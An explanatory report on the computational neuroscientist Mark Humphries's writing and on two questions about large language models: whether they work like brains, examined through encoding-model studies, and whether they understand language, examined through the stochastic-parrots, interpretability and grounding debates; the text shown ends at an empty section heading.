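# Mark Humphries on large language models, brains and understanding

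## Who Mark Humphries is and what can be read of their views

Mark Humphries is a computational neuroscientist, someone who studies nervous systems with mathematics and computer models, and holds a chair at the University of Nottingham. Humphries also writes about the brain for general readers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Its release gave Humphries's readers reason to ask a neuroscientist whether such a network works like a brain and whether it understands the language it produces. A Canadian historian of the same name also writes about language models, and the two are easy to confuse.

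Mark Humphries is a neuroscientist who did a doctorate and postdoctoral research at the University of Sheffield. Humphries then held a three-year fellowship at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and a senior fellowship from the UK's Medical Research Council at the University of Manchester, according to *Mark Humphries*, a contributor page in The Transmitter, an online magazine for neuroscientists. Humphries did the doctorate with Kevin Gurney, according to the notes to *Mark Humphries*, an episode of the podcast Stimulating Brains from around the time Humphries's book came out. In 2001 Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave published an influential model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain that help to select the next action and that Humphries still studies.

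On a University of Nottingham staff page, Humphries uses the label "systems neuroscientist" but adds that the lab uses computational and statistical models where others use animals. The lab analyses recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. It mainly studies how their joint activity carries information about the past, present and future, and how that information guides behaviour. The 17 papers in the University of Nottingham's *Professor Mark Humphries's Outputs*, dated 2015 to early 2025, range from the locomotion of the sea slug *Aplysia* to learning in the prefrontal cortex and the origins of Parkinson's disease. None of the titles concerns language models. The paper closest to this report's subject is probably Humphries (2020), on whether simplified descriptions of neural recordings show how circuits compute.

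### The writing for general readers

Princeton University Press published *The Spike* (Humphries, 2021) more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The book follows a single electrical pulse from the retina through the brain to the spinal cord during the 2.1 seconds in which someone sees the last cookie in a box and reaches for it.

The Spike is also the name of a publication on Medium. Humphries writes in *A review of the year in (systems) neuroscience, from The Spike* that it launched in 2016 because systems neuroscience is daunting for newcomers and hard even for insiders to keep up with. The publication runs an annual review of the year in neuroscience. Humphries announced the tenth in *Review of 2025 in neuroscience*, a short mailing list message that doesn't describe the review's contents.

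Most of Humphries's essays are in The Spike. This account does not draw on them, on the text of the book, or on any interview given since ChatGPT's release. In the columns described below, Humphries takes no position on whether language models work like brains or whether they understand language. The essays may well contain one, since at least three of the yearly reviews (2023, 2024 and 2025) cover years when language models were hard for any neuroscientist to ignore.

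The columns appeared in The Transmitter from 2024 onwards. *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience* and *The challenge of defining a neural population* (2025) are about how to read neural recordings and don't discuss language models. The Transmitter (2024) listed the first among its staff's five favourite essays and columns of that year. Two other columns touch on artificial intelligence.

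Humphries discusses LLMs most fully in *Imagining the ultimate systems neuroscience paper*, a column published in The Transmitter on 2 December 2024. In its thought experiment, researchers have recorded every spike of every neuron in one person's brain from birth to death, along with every movement and nearly everything the person saw and heard. They train a network with 1,000 layers and 2 trillion adjustable weights to predict behaviour from neural activity over half of the lifespan. On the other half, its predictions reach an R² of 0.99, meaning that they account for 99% of the variation in behaviour. Humphries names the network TraGeDy Net. The name is a pointed joke, because regularised regression, a far simpler statistical method, reaches 0.92 on the same data. The researchers leave that comparison in supplementary figure 131, where readers are unlikely to see it.

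Humphries objects that no one could read such a paper, and some real papers are already close to unreadable. Humphries proposes a "paper-bot", a language model that sits on top of the data. Readers would ask it their own questions instead of working through a fixed text. They could ask whether TraGeDy Net did meaningfully better than the simple regression, and get the statistical test that the authors neglected to run. "Meta-bots" would combine the data of many studies.

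In all of this, Humphries treats the language model as an instrument. Humphries's claims that LLMs can plot graphs, answer queries about sources, and summarise and even criticise a paper are about their output. Someone who thinks good criticism requires comprehension could take the last claim as a concession that LLMs comprehend, but Humphries does not draw that inference. The column also does not discuss what happens when a paper-bot gives a wrong answer, which is a gap in a proposal to let bots replace papers.

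The other, later column is *The limits of neuroscience*, in The Transmitter. In it, Humphries asks whether neuroscience could ever end because neuroscientists had understood the brain. That would require the knowledge to be finite, physically accessible to researchers, and comprehensible to human minds. Humphries finds reasons to doubt each condition. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that every good explanation raises new problems, so knowledge has no end. Recording and stimulating most of a brain's neurons with light might take so many photons that the heat would change the activity under study. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that human minds are closed to the concepts that would explain consciousness, much as an armadillo's mind is closed to mathematics.

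Humphries then multiplies the probabilities of the three conditions. At 0.79 each, the chance that all three hold is about 0.49. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, and the figure would be higher if success on one made success on another more likely. Humphries ends the column with a more modest goal, which is to predict the brain well enough to repair it, and sees artificial intelligence as an encouraging precedent. Over the past decade, Humphries writes, the ability to predict "has far outstripped our ability to understand", in fields from face recognition to language generation.

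That line is about scientists' understanding falling behind, and is not a verdict on chatbots. People can build a system that generates language without being able to explain how it does so, whether or not the system itself understands anything.

### Two separate questions

Writers on chatbots often move from whether chatbots understand to whether they resemble the brain without marking the change. In *What ChatGPT understands*, the introduction to a Stanford University podcast episode, Weiler begins with the familiar charge that chatbots are only statistical algorithms and do not really understand, then proposes to talk about their similarities to the brain. But knowing whether chatbots resemble the brain does not tell us whether they understand, or vice versa.

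A system can resemble a brain in important ways without understanding language. The sea slug in Humphries's research is an example. Its nervous system is made of living neurons that signal by spikes and control a body. In those respects it is much more like a human brain than any language model is, but nobody thinks it understands sentences.

The reverse case is harder to illustrate, since humans are the only uncontested example of something that understands language. But suppose understanding consists in certain abilities, such as drawing the right inferences from a sentence, noticing when it contradicts an earlier one, and acting on it correctly. Then anything with those abilities understands, whatever its parts are and however they are arranged. If understanding instead requires grounding, the connection of words to what they refer to, for instance through perception and action, then a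 network whose inner activity closely matched brain recordings might still not understand.

The two questions require different evidence. To find out whether a model works like a brain, researchers compare its structure, learning or internal activity with those of brains, and it may match on one of these but not the others. To find out whether it understands, they need an account of what understanding is and tests of whether the model meets it. Human brains are the only known case of language understanding, so a deep resemblance to them would be some evidence that a model understands, though how much depends on which features of the brain make understanding possible.

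### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: common words usually have a token to themselves, and rare ones split into several. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, then its probability is

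p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot's reply is the result of many such rounds.

An example with only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, shows what temperature does. At T = 1, the first token has a probability of 73 per cent. This rises to 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 62 per cent at T = 2. Text therefore becomes less predictable and more varied as the temperature rises. The Wolfram Institute's 2023 walkthrough, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, produces tables of such probabilities with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model small enough to run on a desktop computer. It explains that the term "temperature" comes from statistical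 physics, which uses the same exponential form, and that no other physical connection is known.

The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the first stage of training, the network receives stretches of real text and assigns a probability p to the token that came next. Its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. In models that write text, each token draws only on those before it.

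A network with only this training continues a text rather than answering a question. Given one exam question, it may produce another, since exam questions tend to come in lists. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, and reward answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. The finished model still produces one token at a time. But people often call it a next-word predictor in arguments about understanding, and that description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, which reward whole answers rather than matching an existing text.

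### How neurons signal

Most neurons in the brain signal to one another by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The Transmitter's *Neural coding* traces the evidence to two 1926 articles in which Edgar Douglas Adrian showed that neurons communicate through trains of spikes. A spike that reaches a neuron nudges the voltage across the neuron's membrane up or down. If enough upward nudges arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires its own spike, which lasts about a millisecond and travels along its fibre to other neurons. Stronger input makes spikes come sooner or more often but does not make them larger.

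Timing therefore matters. Humphries points out in the column on averaging in The Transmitter that a neuron has only the spikes arriving from moment to moment, and that any single input sends few of them. *Networks of neural dynamics*, UKRI's public summary of a research grant held at Nottingham, gives two examples of how groups of cells can coordinate their spikes. Some groups fire together in response to a sudden noise. Others fire in a fixed sequence, which holds the memory of a walk from the front door to the bus stop.

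Artificial networks began as a simplification of this picture. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices can carry out simple calculations. A unit that switches on only when both of its two inputs are on computes "and"; a unit with a lower threshold, which needs only one input, computes "or". Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025) that the two were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network. The units in a language model descend from theirs and still combine many inputs into one output, but the output is a graded number, computed afresh each time the network runs, and there are no spikes.

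## Whether language models work like brains

Language models have no spikes, which is their most obvious difference from brains but may not be the most important one. A unit's graded output can represent a firing rate, the number of spikes a neuron produces per second, and many neuroscientists also describe neurons this way. This simplification omits a lot, including the timing of individual spikes. Quanta Magazine describes real neurons as coming in many types, each with thousands of connections, and controlled by molecules released on precise timescales. But even a perfect account of the single neuron would not explain how neurons work together, and language models and brains differ more fundamentally in that respect.

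The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano sets out those differences in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter. In its introduction to an interview with Buonomano, The Transmitter (2025) says the essay argues that AI will probably continue to succeed while moving away from neuroscience.

### Recurrence, memory and time

The brain is full of recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into it, so its present state depends on its past state. Layers of the cortex constantly send signals both forward and back (Tufts Now, 2023), whereas activity in a transformer runs only from the first layer to the last. Buonomano concludes that transformers have no working memory of their own, because the text, which grows by one token each round, serves as an external one.

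A language model does, however, use its past activity. Through attention, the calculation for the latest token draws on internal activity computed for every earlier token, and most software stores that activity to avoid recomputing it. This record grows with each token, and later tokens do not alter what is already there. A recurrent network instead has to fit whatever it needs from the past into a present state of fixed size. The brain probably has to do something similar, since someone who has listened to an hour-long story has no transcript to consult.

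Transformers also tag each token with its position (first, second and so on), but nothing in the network tracks how long anything took. If the computer stopped for an hour between two tokens, the network would produce the same probabilities afterwards. Buonomano gives the example of asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, which it could not do properly without running a separate program.

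In brains, the meaning of a neuron's activity can change within milliseconds. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* reports that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, switch from a code suited to detecting a face to one for identifying whose it is within about 20 milliseconds. Doris Tsao, whose team made the discovery, says this area had been the "poster child" for the idea that brains work like deep networks, in which each unit has a fixed function.

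Engineers gave up recurrence because training a recurrent network means passing an error signal back through every time step, and the signal tends to shrink or grow at each one. After 100 steps, a signal that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step has less than 0.003 per cent of it left, while one that grows by a factor of 1.1 is almost 14,000 times as large. Transformers avoid this long chain, but they use a great deal of energy, which is one reason researchers are looking again at designs closer to recurrent networks, such as Mamba. Buonomano doubts that these designs are much more like the brain, since they often rely on operations that suit digital computers better than neurons.

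### One step of attention

Attention is one such operation. In cognitive neuroscience, the word means selective processing guided by expectations or will, while in a transformer it means assigning a strength to the relation between each pair of tokens.

The network turns each token's activity into three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products. Suppose that the query is (1, 0) and that two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are

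(1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

(1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0

The exponential formula that produces token probabilities then turns the scores into weights:

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 and e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27

The updated token receives 0.73 of the first token's value and 0.27 of the second's. If those values were (10, 0) and (0, 10), it would receive (7.3, 2.7). Real transformers first divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √2, which would change the weights to 0.67 and 0.33.

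It is easy to imagine neurons producing the queries and keys. The network computes these by multiplying activity by connection weights, which stay fixed after training. The strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, acts much like a weight, and the receiving neuron adds up its inputs.

Multiplying a query by a key is harder, because both depend on the current text. The effect of one neuron's spikes would have to scale with what another neuron was doing at that moment, as if the synapse between them changed strength with every word. Adding the inputs doesn't achieve this, because doubling both 2 and 3 raises their sum from 5 to 10 but their product from 6 to 24. Buonomano calls the operation "at best" awkward to implement with neurons.

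A circuit could in principle multiply two signals, if awkwardly, by compressing them, adding them and expanding the result, since log(xy) = log x + log y. But a transformer multiplies signals for a huge number of token pairs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, matching each token with itself and all those before it makes about 500,000 pairs, and the network goes through them many times across its layers.

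None of this rules out that the two systems represent similar things. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock work differently, yet the internal state of each tracks the same time. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that if a model and the brain's language areas perform similar computations to handle grammar, their internal organisation should show similarities. It finds some, but does not claim a one-to-one match. Language models also learn to predict newline characters, for example, which isn't part of ordinary human linguistic ability.

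### How an encoding model works

Researchers usually look for shared representations with an encoding model, a fitted mapping that predicts brain recordings from a language model's internal activity. The procedure has five steps.

1. People read or hear sentences while researchers record their brain activity. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.
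2. The researchers run the same sentences through a language model and store the activity of some of its units.
3. For each voxel, they look for a weighted sum of the units' activity that fits the recordings, with a penalty on large weights. If y is the recordings, X the model's activity and λ the strength of the penalty, they choose the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to sentences that they left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the actual recordings.
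5. They divide the correlation by a ceiling, which is an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same recordings.

The ceiling allows for noise and makes the comparison resemble one between two people. Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, describes the logic in similar terms in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025). But ceilings can be very low. In a study Schrimpf co-led, the ceiling is a correlation of 0.144 for one set of recordings and 0.559 for another. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a model that reaches the ceiling explains about 2 per cent of the variation in the first set and 31 per cent in the second.

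### The brain's language network

That study is *From Language to Cognition*, by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025). The team, from EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, presented it at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They tested eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points between each model's random starting state and the end of its training on about 300 billion tokens.

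The brain data came from five existing datasets, and for four of these the team used recordings from only five people each. The recordings covered the language network, a set of mostly left-sided brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words, and that do not respond in the same way to music or arithmetic. The team used the same comparison between sentences and lists of non-words to pick out 128 units in each model.

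Models with random weights scored about half as well as trained ones, apparently because of their design. Untrained networks that combined information across a sentence did better than those that used only the last token, and this was true of both recurrent networks and transformers. That supports the idea that different machinery can lead to similar representations.

The match with the brain changed little over the first 128 million tokens of training, then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion, and levelled off or declined. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course, but scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising long after the match had stopped improving.

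AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that learning grammar drives the match. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the plateau, since any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate, even if they are unconnected. The choice of brain region also matters, because activity in a network that takes little part in arithmetic or general reasoning is unlikely to match a model's growing skill at them. The available datasets do not reliably engage the brain networks that are involved in those abilities.

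The plateau counts against the assumption that a more capable model must be more like a brain. So does the study's finding that, with the number of units held at 128, the average match fell as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used encoding models of natural speech and reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. Some of the disagreement may come from the number of units compared, since larger models usually have wider layers, which give the regression more units to fit with. Even the largest Pythia model is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

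Averages can also hide large differences between datasets. AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test on SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its final score, as a fraction of the ceiling, was 1.05 on short written passages but 0.05 on one set of spoken stories. The average over all five datasets was 0.54.

### Brain responses to pictures

A more surprising match comes from vision. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The language model, MPNet, is a transformer built to represent sentences rather than to chat. It received only captions, which five other people had written for each photograph, and turned each caption into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers.

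The researchers set aside 515 photographs that all eight participants had seen three times, and fitted an encoding model on the others. Across large parts of the visual system, the model predicted responses to the 515 about as well as the average of seven participants' responses predicted the eighth's. It also predicted activity from new sentences, in areas that respond to faces and bodies when the sentences were about people, and in areas that respond to places when they were about landscapes and streets.

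Full captions matched the brain better than lists of the objects in the picture, the nouns alone, or an average of the individual words. Doerig and colleagues therefore attribute the match to the model's ability to combine words into a whole scene. It is less clear how much combining the match requires. Scrambling the word order barely changed the embeddings, which still correlated at 0.91 with the originals. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) found that how well a language model's first layer matched the brain almost perfectly predicted how well its later layers did (r = 0.97). It describes the content behind the match as close to a "bag-of-concepts".

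The match does not seem to depend on the brain having language, either. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, compared four humans with six macaques on the same 1,000 captioned images. Models trained only on text predicted visual responses in a very similar pattern in both species. Conwell and colleagues suggest that text reflects the statistical structure of the visual world. For example, dogs appear with leads and grass in sentences as they do in photographs. Because macaques cannot silently caption pictures, the result also eases Doerig and colleagues' worry that the participants were doing so.

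*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) notes that earlier results relied on one collection of captions and one set of human recordings. In its own tests, captions written by AI models often predicted brain activity better than those written by people. But in all these studies, whoever wrote the captions had already done the visual work of turning a photograph into a description. The match with brain activity is therefore evidence about what high-level visual areas represent, and much weaker evidence about how they arrive at it.

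### Predicting the model from the brain

A model can also get a high encoding score when parts of it have no counterpart in the brain. If 20 of a model's 100 units track things that the brain also tracks, the regression can assign weights close to zero to the other 80 and still predict the recordings well. To find those 80, researchers have to predict the activity of the model's units from the brain recordings.

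Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, did this for vision models, not language models. They used neural responses from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. An abstract from the same project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), mentions 288 recording sites in two animals. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds, and 300 more of the same objects as outlines, drawings and the like, according to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which York University published to mark the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence.

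The models with high scores explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In the other direction, the neurons failed to predict many of the models' units. The small number of recording sites is probably not the whole reason, because one monkey's neurons predicted another's about equally well in both directions. The units that did match the neurons also predicted behaviour better.

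It is unclear whether language models show the same asymmetry. Doerig and colleagues fitted a mapping from brain activity to caption embeddings, and used it to pick the closest of 3.1 million captions to what a person had seen. The chosen captions were remarkably accurate. But they scored each embedding as a whole, so their scores don't show how many of its individual numbers the brain activity failed to predict.

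### What a match in recordings means

In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) discusses a related problem, whether the brain itself uses the simple patterns that neuroscientists find in recordings. A recording of N neurons over T time steps is a table with T rows and N columns. Dimension reduction replaces the N columns with d columns, ideally far fewer, each of which is a pattern of activity that many neurons share. The weak principle holds that this is a convenient tool for making sense of the data, while the strong principle holds that the d patterns are the signals the circuit really computes with and that the many neurons are a noisy way of carrying them.

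Counting dimensions does not easily show which principle is right. In the sea slug's escape gallop, five to eight dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variance. In about 10,000 neurons of the mouse visual cortex, 128 dimensions accounted for about 86 per cent. The researchers who made the mouse recordings called that high-dimensional, but Humphries notes it is only about 1 per cent of the possible maximum. Longer time steps also lower the count. Humphries suggests that both principles apply in the brain.

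The paper does not discuss language models, so applying it to them is an inference, not Humphries's own claim. An encoding model also finds patterns common to two sets of numbers. In the spirit of the weak principle, a good score makes a language model useful for predicting brain activity. Concluding that the brain computes as the model does would require something like the strong principle, which the score alone cannot establish. Time steps matter here too, because the scanner in Doerig and colleagues' study took one reading every 1.6 seconds, long enough for a neuron to fire many times. Such recordings could easily miss the fast dynamics in which brains and transformers differ most.

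One way to go beyond prediction is to change the model and see how its match to brain activity changes. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes treating AI models much as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems to perturb and evolve, while accepting that nobody built them to explain the brain. One method, brain-tuning, adjusts a language model so that its internal activity better matches brain recordings.

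In a 2025 column on neural populations in The Transmitter, Humphries raises another difficulty, deciding which neurons to compare. Neuroscientists often use "population" to mean just the neurons they happened to record together, which could be a few hundred with electrodes, up to a million with calcium imaging, or many millions with fMRI. Humphries compares this to defining a human population as the people someone spots from a helicopter over a city block. A better definition would draw boundaries between groups of neurons that have only a weak influence on each other. These groups would change with the state of the brain, for instance when large areas of cortex oscillate together in slow-wave sleep, and Humphries doubts that even they should be called populations.

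This column does not mention language models either. Extended to them, its argument would raise doubts about both sides of AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison. A contrast between sentences and non-words picked out both the brain regions and the 128 model units, but it does not show that either group has dynamics of its own. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the team selected 1,024 or 4,096 units instead. The language network is also more plausibly a real unit than whatever lies under an electrode. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with brain damage confined to language areas, who lose linguistic abilities but keep others, such as mathematics and general reasoning.

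## Whether language models understand language

In a column on the limits of neuroscience in The Transmitter, Humphries comes closest to discussing comprehension when he retells an argument by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, and therefore that nobody can give an objective description of conscious experience that holds across species. Humphries leaves readers to judge such arguments and does not apply them to machines. Conscious experience is also only one of the things people mean when they ask whether a chatbot understands.

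### Four senses of "understand"

Suppose someone at dinner says, "The soup has gone cold." A guest who uses language competently will infer that the soup was warm earlier, take the remark as a hint, and offer to reheat it. Other people can check this from the reply alone.

The guest may also have an internal representation that tracks what the sentence is about, so that something in the guest's brain stands for the soup and its temperature and changes when the pan goes back on the stove. Checking this requires examining what happens inside the brain.

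Grounding connects the guest's words to actual soup. The guest has eaten soup and touched cold things, and could point to the bowl. Finally, there may be an experience of grasping the sentence. People notice it most when a remark in a half-learned foreign language suddenly makes sense.

Humans usually have all four together, so people rarely need to separate them in everyday speech. Other things can have one without another. A thermometer in the bowl has a reading that tracks the soup's temperature, and the soup causes that reading, but the thermometer can't use a sentence.

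### The stochastic parrots argument

The best-known argument that language models don't understand language comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Much of the paper is about other problems, such as bias in training data and the cost of ever larger models.

1. A language is a system of signs, and each sign pairs a form, such as a spelling or a sound, with a meaning.
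2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. The model therefore has no access to meaning.
4. People communicate with intentions, a sense of each other's mental states, and common ground, which is what both sides know they share.
5. A model's text has no intention behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
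6. Readers supply the missing meaning themselves, since they interpret fluent text as though somebody meant it.

Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model stitches together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They also cite evidence from researchers who removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on them. That evidence is about BERT and other models that are many generations old, so the argument now depends mostly on the step from "trained only on form" to "no access to meaning".

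*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds this step convincing if meaning is a relation between language and some reality outside it, because a system that only encounters text has no contact with that reality. But the same definition rules out a translation program that interprets every sentence using a rich internal model of the world, if it built that model from text. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) likewise observes that systems limited to form fail by definition. The step is valid under that definition, but it cannot settle whether a model represents the soup as cold.

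The step fails under other theories of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the argument needs an externalist theory, in which meaning depends on things outside the speaker's head or the machine. In distributional semantics, by contrast, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and text contains many such relations.

The reasoning also has a gap that does not depend on which theory one chooses. A learner can sometimes work out things that the data do not contain. For example, a table of distances between towns contains no map, but if A is 3 km from B, B is 4 km from C, and A is 5 km from C, the towns must form a right-angled triangle, because 3² + 4² = 5². With enough distances, someone could reconstruct the layout of a whole region, but not work out where on Earth it is, which way is north, or whether the map is a mirror image.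 Similarly, a learner might be able to recover much of the world's structure from text without attaching that structure to anything.

The argument about form comes from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which illustrates it with an octopus. As Guerzhoy (2024) recounts in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, the octopus taps an undersea cable that two people on land use to exchange messages in Morse code. It learns the patterns and starts sending messages of its own, which fool the humans until the queries become more complicated.

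This story adds to the definition a prediction that the octopus must eventually fail. If meaning is out of reach by definition, no performance on any query could show otherwise. But performance matters a great deal to the prediction, and the steady rise in what language models can answer counts against the argument. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* also objects that fooling a person is a poor test of understanding, with much the same faults as the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human.

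The claim about intention suited GPT-3, which only continued text, but it fits chatbots less well. Chatbots are trained further on people's reactions to whole answers, so their training does include a listener of sorts. This doesn't prove that a chatbot intends anything. Bender and colleagues suggest judging intent by whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, a new law could give a chatbot communicative intent without changing its weights. Accountability is important, but it is probably separate from comprehension.

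### Replies from what models do

Bender still holds this position. In a 2025 book, she and Alex Hanna write that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, quotes the line in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) and calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. Lupyan takes the use of language as the evidence of competence.

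Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the idea that models only reuse surface patterns. They gave models three families of tasks with features of invented languages, where following the rules often meant going against the most familiar patterns. A system that relied only on familiar patterns should do badly at these tasks. The models' answers shifted in the direction expected if they were responding to meaning. The models treated words that merely appeared in a prompt differently from words they were told to use, and sometimes matched the answer key to a complex translation exactly.

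Performance varied between models, and plausibility still strongly constrained their output. The tests measured behaviour, so they are evidence that the models use language competently but only indirect evidence of what happened inside them. Zimmerman and colleagues argue against a strong version of the parrot claim, that models cannot go beyond statistical pattern matching to abstraction. A defender of the 2021 paper could accept all the results and still deny that the models' words refer to anything.

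Another reply concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such models gain information from their own output, which parrots do not. To multiply 17 by 24, for instance, a model can write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two results to get 408. The paper grants that even advanced models lack a firm connection to truth and still resemble parrots in that respect.

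### Evidence from inside models

The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, calls an explanation deflationary if it shows that something is simpler than it first appeared. The example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that kept a conversation going by repeating what people typed with small changes. That trick accounts for what ELIZA did. Saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" does not explain how the network gets the words right, though it sounds like the same kind of explanation. The network might do so by building representations of what the text is about.

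*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who looked for such representations in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. Their method resembled an encoding model, but instead of predicting brain recordings from a language model's activity, they predicted the latitude and longitude of the places the model was reading about. It worked even for places that weren't used in the fitting. Although the models had learned only from text, their activity contained something like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark found similar structure for time.

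A successful prediction shows only that the information is present. The model might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a test of whether a model plans ahead. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in 2024. Many of the stand-in's units, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and had it write the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that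 ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended sensibly in "green".

This is good evidence that a model can represent a word several tokens before producing it, and that the representation shapes the words in between. It also shows that a model can plan even though it produces one token at a time. But the stand-in is an imperfect copy, and the researchers got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Rhyme also depends partly on sound, so the experiment tests planning better than it tests meaning. To test meaning more directly, researchers could look for activity that tracks the soup's change from warm to cold as a model reads about it, then reverse that activity and see whether the model still offers to heat the soup.

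Together, the two studies are evidence against the claim that language models produce text without any model of the world. They do not satisfy externalists, who think it matters how a representation came about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the representations in language models came from predicting text, without bodily action, social life or any inquiry that aims at truth.

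### Grounding

The philosopher John Searle gave the older form of this worry in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The person follows the rules to answer questions in fluent Chinese, but understands none of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese.

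In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the problem as one of symbol grounding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more characters. An English reader would have the same trouble if a dictionary defined "cold" as "low in temperature", "temperature" as "degree of heat", and "heat" as "the opposite of cold". At some point a symbol has to connect to something outside language, such as perception or interaction with the world.

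On Harnad's account, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from a description, without ever seeing a zebra. But some words must first be learned through direct contact with the things they name, and a model trained only on text has had no such contact.

The strongest reply draws on externalism itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. A language model learned the word "soup" from people who have eaten soup, so its word may refer to soup in the same way. This works only if the model takes part in the community's use of words as Putnam did. He used "elm" to mean whatever the experts meant by it, and it is unclear whether a model does anything comparable.

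*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounding altogether. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in treating language as the totality of texts, with frequency as its organising principle, and calls "grounded meaning" a requirement of the critics' theory. Like Bender and Koller, it settles the matter by definition, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It also leaves unanswered Harnad's question of how words connect to things like soup.

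Many current models also learn from images, which connects the word "soup" to pictures of soup, so Harnad's dictionary comparison fits them less well. People also dispute whether pictures are enough or a system must also act on things and find out when it is wrong, but the text-only argument has no bearing on that.

### Formal and functional competence

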